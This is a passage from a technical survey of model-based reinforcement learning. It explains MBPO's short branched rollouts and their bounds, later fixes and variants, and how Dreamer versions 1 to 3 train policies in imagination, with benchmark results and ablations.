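The best-known algorithm with short rollouts is model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *When to Trust Your Model*. Several earlier methods simulated whole episodes from the starting state, which tied rollout length to task length. Some researchers had shortened the benchmark tasks to make this workable. MBPO uses branched rollouts, which start from states anywhere in the agent's real experience and run for only $k$ steps. Sutton's Dyna is the special case $k=1$.

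MBPO's world model is an ensemble of seven neural networks. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward and for every coordinate of the next state. The variance represents randomness in the environment. Each network trains on a different random resample of the data, so their predictions tend to differ where data are scarce. At every imagined step, MBPO picks one network at random and samples the next state from its prediction, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit the errors of any single network.

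Training then repeats a cycle:

1. Fit the ensemble to all the real transitions in the replay buffer, the store of the agent's experience.
2. Take a step in the real environment with the current policy and add it to the buffer.
3. Draw real states at random from the buffer, roll the current policy forward $k$ steps in the model from each, and store the results separately. The usual setting is 400 rollouts for every real step.
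4. Update the policy and the critic 20 to 40 times, mostly on imagined transitions.

Steps 2 to 4 run 1,000 times before the algorithm refits the ensemble.

MBPO trains its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free method that can learn from stored experience. SAC's critic learns by bootstrapping to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The actor shifts towards a distribution in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its estimated value, which favours better actions but keeps some randomness so that the policy continues to explore. Ordinary SAC makes about one update per real step, because repeated updates on the same data tend to destabilise it. MBPO can make many more because its imagined transitions provide enough fresh data.

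This design relies heavily on the critic. With $\gamma=0.99$, the first 15 steps carry only 14 per cent of the total discounted weight, and the other 86 per cent comes from bootstrapping.

### Three bounds and one measurement

Janner and colleagues wanted a guarantee that a policy which improves in the model also improves in reality. Write $\eta[\pi]$ for the policy's real return and $\hat\eta[\pi]$ for its return in the model. Let $\epsilon_m$ be the model's average error, in total variation distance, on the states of the policy that collected the data, taken at the worst time step. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the largest total variation distance, in any state, between the old policy and the new one. Theorem 4.1 covers full-length rollouts. With its terms combined, the bound is

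$$\eta[\pi]\ge\hat\eta[\pi]-\frac{2r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\big(\gamma\,\epsilon_m+2\,\epsilon_\pi\big)$$

If the policy's return in the model rises by more than the penalty on the right, its real return must rise too. As with the simulation lemma, the penalty grows with the square of the effective horizon. For $\gamma=0.99$, rewards of at most 1 and both errors equal to 0.01, the penalty is 598, while no policy's return can exceed 100.

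Theorem 4.2 covers branched rollouts, in which the old policy acts in the real environment up to the branch and the new policy then acts in the model for $k$ steps. Simplified in the same way, the bound is

$$\eta[\pi]\ge\eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi]-\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_\pi+2\,\epsilon_\pi+k\,(\epsilon_m+2\,\epsilon_\pi)\right]$$

The term with $\gamma^k$ is the cost of starting from the old policy's states, and it shrinks as the new policy gets more steps of its own. The last term is the cost of relying on the model, and it grows with $k$. This looks like a trade-off with a best rollout length somewhere in the middle, but subtracting the penalty for $k$ steps from the penalty for $k+1$ gives

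$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big[\epsilon_m+(2-\gamma^k)\,\epsilon_\pi\Big]$$

Since $\gamma^k$ is at most 1, this is positive whenever the policy has changed. Every extra step loosens the guarantee, even for a model that makes no errors on its data ($\epsilon_m=0$). Taken literally, the theorem implies that $k=0$ is best, which means training on old real data and never using the model.

The cause is the $2\epsilon_\pi$ in the last term. The proof has a bound on the model's error only for the old policy's data, so it assumes the largest possible error wherever the new policy behaves differently. This amounts to assuming that the model doesn't generalise.

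Theorem 4.3 instead uses $\epsilon_{m'}$, the model's error on the new policy's own states. (The theorem's statement in the main text averages over the old policy's states, but the proof in the appendix uses the new policy's.) After combining its first two terms, the bound is

$$\eta[\pi]\ge\eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi]-2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{k\,\epsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

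Adding one imagined step to a $k$-step rollout tightens the guarantee as long as $\epsilon_{m'}<\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$. The first step ($k=0$) therefore tightens it if the model's error is smaller than the change in the policy.

To find out whether real models could meet this condition, Janner and colleagues trained a model on one policy's data, went on improving the policy without retraining the model, and measured the model's error on each new policy along the way. The error rose as the policy moved away from the data, but it rose more slowly when the model had more training data. They approximate it by a straight line,

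$$\epsilon_{m'}\approx\epsilon_m+\epsilon_\pi\frac{d\epsilon_{m'}}{d\epsilon_\pi}$$

Theorem 4.2 in effect fixes the slope at 2. Theorem 4.3 supports using the model if the true slope is below 1 and $\epsilon_m$ is small enough.

The argument justifies using a model, but it doesn't show that rollouts should be very short. With $\gamma=0.99$, the best length under Theorem 4.3 is 11 steps if the model's error is nine tenths of the policy change, and 69 steps if it is half the policy change. For a policy change of 0.01 and a model error of 0.005, the penalty falls from 200 at $k=0$ to about 169 at $k=69$, which is still more than the maximum return, so the guarantee remains empty. The theorems also leave out errors in the critic, even though short rollouts depend on the critic. Janner and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis does not by itself yield an algorithm, and they chose the rollout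 lengths separately for each task.

### What MBPO achieved in 2019

The tests used the full 1,000-step versions of simulated robot tasks from the OpenAI Gym benchmark, which run on the MuJoCo physics engine. MBPO learned much faster than the model-free methods of the time and reached similar final scores. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. It needed 14 minutes of simulated time on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 40 minutes on Walker2d, a two-legged one.

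The rollouts were short on every task. The rollout length $k$ stayed at 1 on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, rose from 1 to 15 over the first 100,000 real steps on Hopper, and rose from 1 to 25 on Ant and Humanoid.

Janner and colleagues then varied the rollout length on Hopper. Keeping $k$ at 1 preserved much of the benefit, and they call this single-step baseline "surprisingly difficult to beat". Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. Rollouts of 200 steps produced worse policies than shorter ones even though they considered the model accurate enough for that length, so prediction error alone may not explain the advantage of short rollouts.

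Two further checks support the design. When SAC was given as many updates as MBPO but no model, it learned only marginally faster than usual, so MBPO's gain came from the imagined data. The trained Hopper policy's returns in the model also closely tracked its returns in the real environment, while on other tasks the model tended to underestimate the real returns. If the policy had been exploiting the model's mistakes, its returns in the model would have been too high.

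### Where MBPO failed

MBPO became the basis for many later algorithms, most of them tested on the same Gym tasks. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) tested it on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a benchmark with similar robots and the same physics engine. They fixed the rollout length at one step, a setting that matched the original MBPO's efficiency and beat SAC on six Gym tasks. On six of the 15 Control Suite tasks, MBPO never improved on a random policy, while SAC with the same settings learned normally.

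Compounding error can't explain these failures, because a one-step rollout never feeds a prediction back into the model. The model's one-step predictions were already bad on the failing tasks, where its error settled above 25 per cent of the size of the quantity it was predicting, and above 100 per cent on the two hopper tasks. On the Gym tasks, the error settled well below 25 per cent. On a task in which a humanoid has to stand up, even a small share of imagined data severely damaged the policy. Larger networks and more training reduced the model's error but did not fix the policy.

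With the simulator itself in place of the learned model, MBPO could learn on tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of the six tasks tested it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil concluded that the gap between the two benchmarks was fundamental.

Their follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025), largely overturned that conclusion by tracing the failures to two details of how MBPO trains its model. First, one network predicts both the reward and the state, but MBPO does not put them on a common scale. In the humanoid task, the state loss was so much larger than the reward loss that the model predicted rewards near zero. The critic trained mostly on these predictions, so it learned to assign little value to any action. Second, the model predicts the change in state instead of the next state,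 which made its predictions far more uncertain in the same task.

The follow-up reports that MBPO failed on seven of the 15 tasks. Rescaling the targets and predicting the next state directly let it beat SAC on five of those seven, without losing its strong results in Gym. Neither change was enough alone. Two later variants that filter, penalise or reject uncertain predictions had the same failures, and the same two changes fixed them. So short rollouts prevent errors from compounding, but they don't help when the model is wrong at the first step.

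### Stopping where the model is unsure

A model is usually accurate in some states and not in others, so a single rollout length may not suit the whole task. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the planning horizon for each state according to the model error that accumulates from there. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, applied a similar idea to MBPO in the MACURA algorithm.

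MACURA stops a rollout when the networks in its ensemble disagree too much. At each imagined step, it compares the predictions of every pair of networks and averages the differences. It measures each difference with a variant of the Jensen–Shannon divergence that has an exact formula for Gaussian predictions, which matters because the algorithm computes it for every transition. If the average exceeds a threshold, MACURA discards that step and ends the rollout.

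MACURA updates its threshold automatically. After the first step from each batch of real states, it finds the level of disagreement that 95 per cent of the predictions stay below. It averages this level over all batches so far and multiplies the average by a factor $\xi$, which the designer chooses. These predictions start from states in the training data, so they should show how much uncertainty is normal.

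Frauenknecht and colleagues prove a bound that depends only on the model's worst error inside the trusted region. That error still accumulates with every step, so they also cap rollouts at ten steps. The bound holds only if both the imagined rollout and the corresponding real one stay inside the region, but the algorithm can check only the imagined one. The bound also assumes that predictions are accurate when the networks agree, though the networks can all make the same wrong prediction.

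On five Gym tasks, MACURA's final scores matched or exceeded SAC's, and it learned substantially faster than MBPO on most of them, especially Ant and Humanoid. On Walker, MBPO used one-step rollouts throughout, while MACURA's rollouts started short and grew longer as the model improved. Early in training, their average length could fall below one step because the algorithm can reject the first prediction.

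Part of MACURA's advantage came from exploring the real environment with noise correlated over time, while MBPO in the main comparison explored without added noise. With the same noise, MBPO using its hand-tuned rollout lengths could compete with MACURA on some tasks. MACURA's factor $\xi$ also needed tuning, from 0.3 on Walker to 30 on Hopper.

On Humanoid, training became unstable when the threshold $\xi$ was either too loose or too strict. Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute the instability under loose thresholds to model exploitation. Under strict thresholds, they think the surviving rollouts covered too narrow a range of states and the critic overfitted to them.

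### Predicting several steps at once

The recursion arises because the model takes its own output as input. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) removed that feedback in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* by training a separate predictor for each number of steps. The third predictor, for example, takes the real starting state and three actions, and outputs the state after the third action. During a rollout, the policy still chooses its next action based on the predicted state, but every prediction starts from the same real state.

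In a rollout of $H$ steps, an error that a one-step model makes at step $h$ can affect all $H-h$ later rewards, so Asadi and colleagues' bound on the value error counts it $H-h$ times. Their bound for a multi-step model, which has a separate predictor for each distance, counts each error once. If all the errors were the same size, the total for an eight-step rollout would be 28 errors with the one-step model and 7 with the multi-step model. This advantage depends on the error of the direct predictions growing slowly with distance. They prove that it does for one class of networks, but their proof assumes that the training error is the same at every distance, and an eight-step prediction may well be harder to fit than a one-step prediction.

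The experiments tested rollouts of up to eight steps on three small control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm, and landing a spacecraft. They used the model to improve the critic's targets. Over 100 runs on each problem, the multi-step model matched or beat the one-step model, and its predictions were more accurate further into the future. Training $H$ predictors takes $H$ times as much computation as training one, although the total running time less than doubled. All three problems have only a few possible actions, so the results provide little evidence about complex robots.

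*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) applies the idea to a simulated humanoid with 61 action dimensions. The policy outputs a short chunk of actions, and the model predicts all the resulting latent states in a single pass. The agent carries out only the first action and then chooses a new chunk, so it can still react to what happens. Unlike MBPO, the method computes how the predicted return would change with each action and adjusts the policy to raise that return. With a one-step model, this calculation has to run back through every imagined step, and the updates can become very large or vanish.

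The method had the best average score across 19 tasks with three runs each, ahead of SAC, DreamerV3 (which trains in imagination), and TD-MPC2 (which searches with its model before acting). It needed about half of TD-MPC2's training time. On a real four-legged robot, its policy kept the robot standing on two legs for 20 seconds in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 4 of 10 for SAC.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from avoiding compounding error. When Song and colleagues kept the chunked policy but went back to a one-step model, the score on the walking task fell from 954 to 22. They attribute the drop mainly to unstable updates, but they also measured prediction error separately and found that it grew much faster with the one-step model.

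Even without the feedback, the chunk model's error rose with the length of the chunk. The policy did best with chunks of 2 and 4 steps and worse with 5.

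## The case for training wholly in imagination: Dreamer, versions 1 to 3

MBPO runs its model for a few steps at a time and still mixes some real transitions into the policy's training. In the Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, the policy learns only from imagined rollouts. Real experience trains the world model and supplies the states from which the rollouts start. The case for Dreamer is that a policy doesn't need to train on real transitions if the model predicts in a suitable latent space and a good critic estimates the return after the last imagined step. This case doesn't depend on long rollouts, since Dreamer's are about 15 steps, no longer than MBPO's longest on Hopper.

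In *Dream to Control*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) applied version 1 to simulated robots, with camera images as the only input. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) presented version 2, which learned to play Atari games. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, presented version 3, which handles more than 150 tasks with a single configuration.

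### The recurrent state-space model

A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Dreamer's world model, a recurrent state-space model, therefore carries a summary forward from step to step. This summary, called the latent state, consists of a deterministic part $h_t$ and a random part $z_t$. A recurrent network computes $h_t$ from the previous latent state and the last action, and $h_t$ can hold information for many steps. The random part $z_t$ is sampled from a probability distribution and can represent things that the past does not determine, such as where a new enemy will appear.

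The model has six components:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Recurrent network:}\quad & h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\\
\text{Encoder:}\quad & z_t\sim q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\\
\text{Predictor:}\quad & \hat z_t\sim p(\hat z_t\mid h_t)\\
\text{Decoder:}\quad & \hat x_t\sim p(\hat x_t\mid h_t,z_t)\\
\text{Reward head:}\quad & \hat r_t\sim p(\hat r_t\mid h_t,z_t)\\
\text{Continuation head:}\quad & \hat c_t\sim p(\hat c_t\mid h_t,z_t)
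\end{aligned}$$

The encoder and the predictor both output a distribution for the random part, but the encoder uses $h_t$ and the image $x_t$, while the predictor uses only $h_t$. There are no images in imagination, so the recurrent network receives the predictor's sample instead of the encoder's, together with the policy's next action.

The decoder reconstructs the image from the latent state, and the continuation head gives the probability that the episode continues. Dreamer uses the decoder only to train the model. Imagined rollouts don't generate images, so version 2 could run 2,500 of them in parallel on one graphics processor (GPU).

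In version 1, $z_t$ was a list of 30 numbers drawn from Gaussian distributions. Version 2 replaced them with 32 categorical variables, each with 32 classes. This raised scores on 42 of 55 Atari games and lowered them on 8. Hafner and colleagues didn't know why, but one of their hypotheses is that a Gaussian has a single peak, while games often have several distinct outcomes, such as an enemy that either vanishes or stays. A categorical variable can give probability to each outcome without giving any to the values in between.

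### The training loss, term by term

The model trains on sequences from the replay buffer. In version 3, the loss at each step is

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal L_t=\;&\underbrace{-\ln p(x_t\mid h_t,z_t)}_{\text{image}}\;\underbrace{-\ln p(r_t\mid h_t,z_t)}_{\text{reward}}\;\underbrace{-\ln p(c_t\mid h_t,z_t)}_{\text{continuation}}\\
&+\underbrace{\max\!\big(1,\mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p]\big)}_{\text{dynamics}}+0.1\,\underbrace{\max\!\big(1,\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)]\big)}_{\text{representation}}
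\end{aligned}$$

Here $q$ is the encoder's distribution and $p$ is the predictor's. The symbol sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats the term in brackets as a constant.

- The image term stops the latent state from losing what is on the screen. Without it, the model would learn mainly about things that have already brought reward, and rewards may be rare.
- The reward term makes the latent state predict reward, which is what the policy maximises in imagination.
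- The continuation term prevents the model from crediting the policy with rewards after the episode would have ended.
- The dynamics term moves the predictor towards the encoder. It keeps imagined states close to the ones the encoder would have produced from real images.
- The representation term moves the encoder towards the predictor. It discourages the encoder from filling the latent state with unpredictable detail.

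The encoder could minimise the last two terms by giving the same output for every image. The predictor would then always be right, but the latent state would contain no information about the image. Version 3 discourages this in two ways. First, the representation term has a tenth of the weight of the dynamics term, so most of the adjustment falls on the predictor. This is KL balancing, which version 2 introduced in a slightly different form. Second, the $\max(1,\cdot)$, or "free bits", switches both terms off once the divergence is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), leaving only the image, reward and continuation terms to drive learning. If the encoder put all its probability on one latent state, the divergence would be 1 nat when the predictor gave that state a probability of 37 per cent.

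Every term in the loss starts from latent states that the encoder computed from real images, so the loss measures one-step error and does not directly penalise error that compounds over multiple steps.

### One update of the policy

An update to the policy goes as follows:

1. Draw real sequences from the replay buffer and encode them. Every latent state in them becomes the start of a rollout. In version 1, a batch held 50 sequences of 50 steps.
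2. From each start, let the actor sample an action and let the recurrent network and the predictor produce the next latent state. Repeat this for about 15 steps, with the world model held fixed.
3. Score every imagined state with the reward head, the continuation head and the critic.
4. Work backwards from the end of each rollout to compute a λ-return for every state in it.
5. Move the critic's values towards the λ-returns.
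6. Adjust the actor so that its actions lead to higher λ-returns.

In the real environment, the agent simply samples actions from the actor, without any search.

The λ-return in step 4 is a compromise between estimates of different lengths. The shortest estimate adds one imagined reward to the critic's value for the next state, and so depends heavily on the critic. The longest adds up all the imagined rewards and uses the critic only at the end, and so depends more on the model. With $v_t$ for the critic's value and $T$ for the last state, the λ-return is

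$$R_T^\lambda=v_T,\qquad R_t^\lambda=r_t+\gamma c_t\big[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1}+\lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda\big]$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the shortest estimate and $\lambda=1$ the longest. Dreamer uses 0.95. (The Nature paper prints $v_t$ inside the bracket. The version 2 paper has the next state's value, which is the standard definition.)

Take a rollout of three steps, from $s_1$ to $s_4$, with rewards of 0, 0 and 1. The critic values $s_2$ at 4, $s_3$ at 5 and $s_4$ at 10, and the episode is certain to continue. With $\gamma=0.9$ to keep the arithmetic simple,

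$$\begin{aligned}
R_4&=10\\
R_3&=1+0.9\,(0.05\times10+0.95\times10)=10\\
R_2&=0+0.9\,(0.05\times5+0.95\times10)=8.775\\
R_1&=0+0.9\,(0.05\times4+0.95\times8.775)=7.68
\end{aligned}$$

The one-step estimate for $s_1$ is 3.6, the two-step estimate is 4.05 and the three-step estimate is 8.1. The λ-return is close to the three-step estimate because that estimate has 90 per cent of the weight. If the critic had valued $s_1$ at 3.5, the λ-return is 4.18 higher, so training raises the critic's estimate and a score-function update makes the first action more likely.

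Suppose the true value of $s_4$ is 2 and the critic was wrong. The λ-return for $s_1$ should have been 2.42, below 3.5, so the update should have made the action less likely. The critic's error would reverse the update even if all three imagined steps were perfect.

### How a short rollout serves a long task

Version 3 uses a discount factor of 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of 333 steps, while a rollout covers about 15. If every step earned the same reward, the imagined rewards would make up only about 3 per cent of the λ-return at the start of a rollout, and the critic's values would make up the rest.

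This works because bootstrapping passes values further back with every update. After enough updates, a reward can influence decisions made hundreds of steps earlier, even though no rollout is that long.

Hafner and colleagues tested how much the critic contributes in version 1 by training an actor without one, so that it maximised only the rewards inside the rollout. They also compared Dreamer with PlaNet, their earlier agent, which learns the same world model but searches for actions at every step and has no critic. With rollouts of 20 steps, Dreamer beat both alternatives on 16 of 20 tasks and tied on the other 4. Its performance also depended much less on rollout length.

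The final scores, out of 1,000, show that a critic is needed when rewards come long after the actions that earn them. At making a two-legged robot walk, where good actions are rewarded almost at once, PlaNet, which has no critic, scored 945 and Dreamer scored 962. When the task was to swing up a pole and only success was rewarded, PlaNet scored less than 1 and Dreamer scored 812.

The critic's errors spread in the same way as its correct values. If the critic overestimated every state's value by the same amount, about 97 per cent of the excess would go into the new targets, so the error would fade slowly, but the ranking of actions would stay nearly unchanged. Errors in only some states are more harmful, because the actor learns to steer towards the states whose values the critic overestimates. The critic's estimate for the final state of each rollout is a weak point, because it enters the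 targets for all the earlier states and the rollout provides nothing to correct it.

Version 3 has several protections for the critic's training. The critic's loss includes a term that keeps its values close to those of a slowly moving average of its past parameters. The critic and the reward head start out predicting zero, because Hafner and colleagues had noticed that randomly initialised networks could predict large rewards and delay learning. The actor trains wholly in imagination, but the critic also trains on replayed real trajectories, with 0.3 of the weight it gives to imagined ones, which helps where rewards are hard to predict.

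### Two ways to train the actor

Version 1 trains the actor by passing gradients back through the model. Everything in an imagined rollout comes from neural networks: the λ-return depends on the predicted rewards and values, these depend on the latent states, and the latent states depend on the actions. The chain rule therefore gives the direction in which to change each action to raise the return. A random draw would normally break the chain, because it has no derivative. Version 1 avoids this by drawing the noise $\epsilon$ first and computing the action as

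$$a=\tanh(\mu+\sigma\epsilon)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are outputs of the actor. With the noise fixed, the action changes smoothly with the actor's parameters.

The alternative is the score-function gradient, which reinforcement learning researchers usually call Reinforce. It uses only the outcome of the rollout, and changes the actor's parameters in the direction

$$\big(R_t^\lambda-v_t\big)\,\nabla\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

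This is the usual actor-critic update, and the model's derivatives don't appear in it.

Gradients through the model give more information per rollout, since they show how to improve every coordinate of every action. But they depend on the model's derivatives, while the training loss measures only the accuracy of its predictions. They can also explode or vanish over many steps. After 15 steps, a gradient multiplied by 1.2 at each step is about 15 times its original size, and one multiplied by 0.8 is about 0.035 times its original size. Score-function gradients avoid both problems and are right on average, but they are noisy because every action in a lucky rollout gets credit. Subtracting $v_t$ from the return reduces the noise.

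The choice is harder in Atari because a joystick has a fixed set of positions, so actions can't be varied slightly, and version 2's latent states are also categorical. The usual workaround is the straight-through estimator, which passes the gradient back as if the sample were the probabilities themselves. The resulting gradient estimates have low variance but are biased.

Hafner and colleagues compared each kind of gradient with a mixture of the two on 55 Atari games. Straight-through gradients alone did worse than the mixture on 44 and better on 5, while score-function gradients alone did worse on 24 and better on 18. The team chose score-function gradients alone for Atari. For robots with continuous actions, gradients through the model still worked substantially better, so version 2 kept using them for those tasks.

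Version 3 uses score-function gradients for both discrete and continuous actions, which removes a setting that users of version 2 had to change between domains. Version 3 therefore also needs accurate predictions from its model, but not accurate derivatives.

### One configuration for many tasks

Researchers normally retune a reinforcement learning algorithm for each new kind of task, largely because the sizes of the inputs, rewards and returns vary widely. A point in Pong is worth 1, while scores in other Atari games reach the hundreds of thousands. Most of the additions in version 3 make learning less sensitive to these sizes.

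Earlier versions of Dreamer needed a different weight on the world model's KL terms for each domain. Detailed 3D scenes contain much that is irrelevant to control, so they need a strong weight that favours simple latent states. In plain games, where a single pixel can matter, the same weight would erase important details. Version 3 uses one setting for both by combining free bits with a small weight on the representation term. It also mixes 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into the outputs of the encoder and the predictor, so that neither can give any class a probability of zero. This prevents spikes in the KL terms.

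*Large numbers.* A squared error on a target of 100,000 can destabilise a network. Version 3 compresses vector inputs, such as joint angles, with the function

$$\operatorname{symlog}(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

which turns 1 into 0.69, 1,000 into 6.9 and 100,000 into 11.5, and treats negative numbers in the same way. Near zero it changes almost nothing.

To handle noisy reward and return targets, the network outputs probabilities for a row of fixed values, or bins, instead of a single number. The bins are close together near zero and further apart away from it. Training uses two-hot encoding, which spreads each target over the two nearest bins. If these were 8 and 12, a target of 9 would put a weight of 0.75 on 8 and 0.25 on 12, which average to 9. The size of the training signal then depends on the probabilities and not on the size of the return. The probabilities can also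 represent a return that is either very high or very low, where a single number would give only the average.

To encourage exploration, the actor gets a small bonus for keeping its choices random. The same bonus suits every task only if returns are of similar size. Version 3 therefore measures the range $S$ between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns and divides the actor's learning signal by $\max(1,S)$. When $S$ is 5,000, an advantage of 500 becomes 0.1. When rewards are very rare and $S$ is only 0.02, the divisor is 1, so the signal stays small, the randomness bonus outweighs it, and the agent keeps exploring. Dividing by $S$ itself would amplify noise 50 times.

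### Results on robots and games

Hafner and colleagues tested version 1 of Dreamer on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with images as the only input. It averaged 823 points after 5 million steps. D4PG, the best model-free agent at the time, averaged 786 after 100 million steps. D4PG had no scores for two of the tasks, and on the other 18 Dreamer averaged 814. D4PG did better on some tasks, such as spinning an object with a finger, where it scored 986 to Dreamer's 499. Dreamer took 3 hours to train per million steps, compared with 11 for PlaNet.

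Version 2 was the first agent to reach human-level Atari scores by learning behaviour entirely inside a separately trained world model. Researchers usually report Atari results on a scale where random play is 0 per cent and a human player is 100 per cent. After 200 million frames of each of 55 games, version 2's median score was 215 per cent, compared with 147 for Rainbow and 129 for IQN, both model-free agents. Hafner and colleagues warn that a median can hide complete failure on almost half of the games. They prefer an average in which the human world record counts as 100 per cent and each game's score is capped at that level. On that measure, version 2 scored 28 per cent and IQN 21.

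Each run took under ten days on one GPU. The policy trained on 468 billion imagined states, nearly 10,000 for every real observation.

Version 3 uses the same settings in eight domains. Hafner and colleagues report that it matched or beat the best specialised agents in nearly all of them:

- On 57 Atari games with 200 million frames each, it outscored MuZero while using a fraction of the computation.
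- On 30 tasks in DMLab, a set of 3D mazes and puzzles, it did better after 100 million frames than two strong model-free agents had done after a billion.
- On robot control from images, it set a new record. On robot control from joint positions and speeds, it matched the best agents.
- On Atari100k, which allows only 400,000 frames or about two hours of play per game, it beat every agent except EfficientZero. That agent also searches before each move, and it restarts levels early to get more varied data.

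### Diamonds in Minecraft

To get a diamond in the video game Minecraft, a player has to obtain a series of items, from a wooden log to an iron pickaxe, in a large, randomly generated world. Experienced players need about 20 minutes. Earlier programs had succeeded only with recordings of human play or a hand-designed sequence of lessons.

Hafner and colleagues ran ten copies of version 3, with its usual settings and no human data, for 100 million steps each. All ten found diamonds. The team also tuned three model-free agents for the task, and the furthest any of them got was the iron pickaxe. Each Dreamer run took nine days on one GPU. According to the project's website, the first diamond came after 30 million steps, or 17 days of play. At the end of training, the agents still found a diamond in only about 0.4 per cent of episodes.

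Some simplifications made this possible. The agent could craft an item with a single action. Blocks also broke much faster than in the normal game, where a player must hold a button for hundreds of steps. An untrained agent choosing randomly among 25 actions would pick the same one 400 times in a row with a probability of about $10^{-560}$.

The reward scheme mattered too. The game runs at 20 steps a second, so an imagined rollout covers less than a second of play and the effective horizon is about 17 seconds. A reward two minutes away is discounted to less than a thousandth of its value. If the diamond had been the only reward, discounting alone would have made it worth almost nothing at the start of an episode. The agent also received a reward of 1 for each of the 11 items leading up to the diamond, which split the task into shorter stages. The Minecraft result is good evidence that a critic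 can extend a 15-step rollout to a few hundred steps, but it doesn't show that Dreamer can plan 20 minutes ahead.

### What the ablations show

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system and measure the loss. The version 2 paper has the most detailed figures, from a slightly earlier form of the agent:

| Removed from version 2 | Median score (human = 100%) | Average with record as cap |
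|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 164% | 25% |
| Reward signal to the latent states | 168% | 24% |
| Categorical latents | 108% | 19% |
| KL balancing | 84% | 16% |
| Score-function gradients | 69% | 15% |
| Image signal to the latent states | 4% | 1% |

In the second row, the reward head still learns to predict rewards, but its errors no longer shape the latent states. This barely changed the agent's performance, whereas cutting off the image signal in the same way made it collapse. Dreamer therefore learns what to represent almost entirely from images, unlike MuZero, whose model learns only from predictions that matter to the task.

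Version 3 gave the same result on a mixed set of 14 tasks. Hafner and colleagues also removed the new techniques one at a time on these tasks. All of them helped on average, and the changes to the KL terms helped most, but each technique was essential on some tasks and irrelevant on others. Among models of 12 million to 400 million parameters, larger ones scored higher and needed less real experience. More training per real step also helped.

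An agent like Dreamer doesn't have to reconstruct images, as long as its latent states have some rich prediction target besides reward. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) removes the decoder and trains the model to predict a compact embedding of the observation instead. On Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, it scored 16.2 per cent, compared with 14.5 for Dreamer 3, a difference within the noise. Removing the decoder without putting anything in its place lowered the score to 3.2 per cent.

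Pixels can be a poor training target for a world model. DreamerV2 did much worse than the model-free agents on only one game, Video Pinball, where the ball is a single pixel. Hafner and colleagues suspect that the image reconstruction loss does too little to make the model represent the ball, since leaving the ball out hardly changes the reconstruction error.

### Agents that have passed Dreamer 3

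On Atari100k, Dreamer 3 has a mean human-normalised score of 125 per cent and a median of 49. Several later world-model agents have higher means. In the comparison in *DyMoDreamer* (2025), the new agent has a mean of 157 per cent and a median of 71. DIAMOND, whose model generates full images, has a mean of 146 per cent, but its median of 37 is lower than Dreamer 3's.

Another benchmark is Craftax-classic, a faster version of Crafter. The agent in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) earned 67.4 per cent of the maximum reward after a million steps. Dreamer 3 earned 53.2 per cent and human players 65.0. A later version of the paper raises the agent's figure to 69.7 per cent, and *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) reports a higher score still. Dedieu and colleagues' agent trains its policy on real as well as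 imagined data, as Dyna did, so the agent that took the record on this benchmark does not train wholly in imagination.

Newer model-free agents mostly still trail Dreamer 3 when data are scarce. The best one in *NASDAQ* (2026) has a mean of 93 per cent on Atari100k. The agent in *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) uses ideas from world models but doesn't train on imagined rollouts. With 10 million frames per game, it reaches 254 per cent, compared with 374 for Dreamer 3. Results are more mixed with 200 million frames. In *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025), a model-free agent scores about three times as much as Dreamer 3 on Beam Rider, while Dreamer 3 scores a third more on Asterix.

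### A strong agent with a weak simulator

The version 2 paper concludes from high scores that the world model is a good substitute for the game. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this conclusion directly in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*. They trained Dreamer 3 in the usual way on Atari100k, froze its final world model, and trained a new policy from scratch inside it with the same learning procedure. If the model were a reliable simulator, the new policy should have played about as well as the original.

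The new policy played worse than the original in 23 of the 26 games. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the original policy scored −5.5 and the new one −20.9. The new policies of four other world-model agents also lost heavily in Pong, although some of their original policies had played nearly perfectly. Each agent had only one training run, but the drop was much larger than the variation between episodes.

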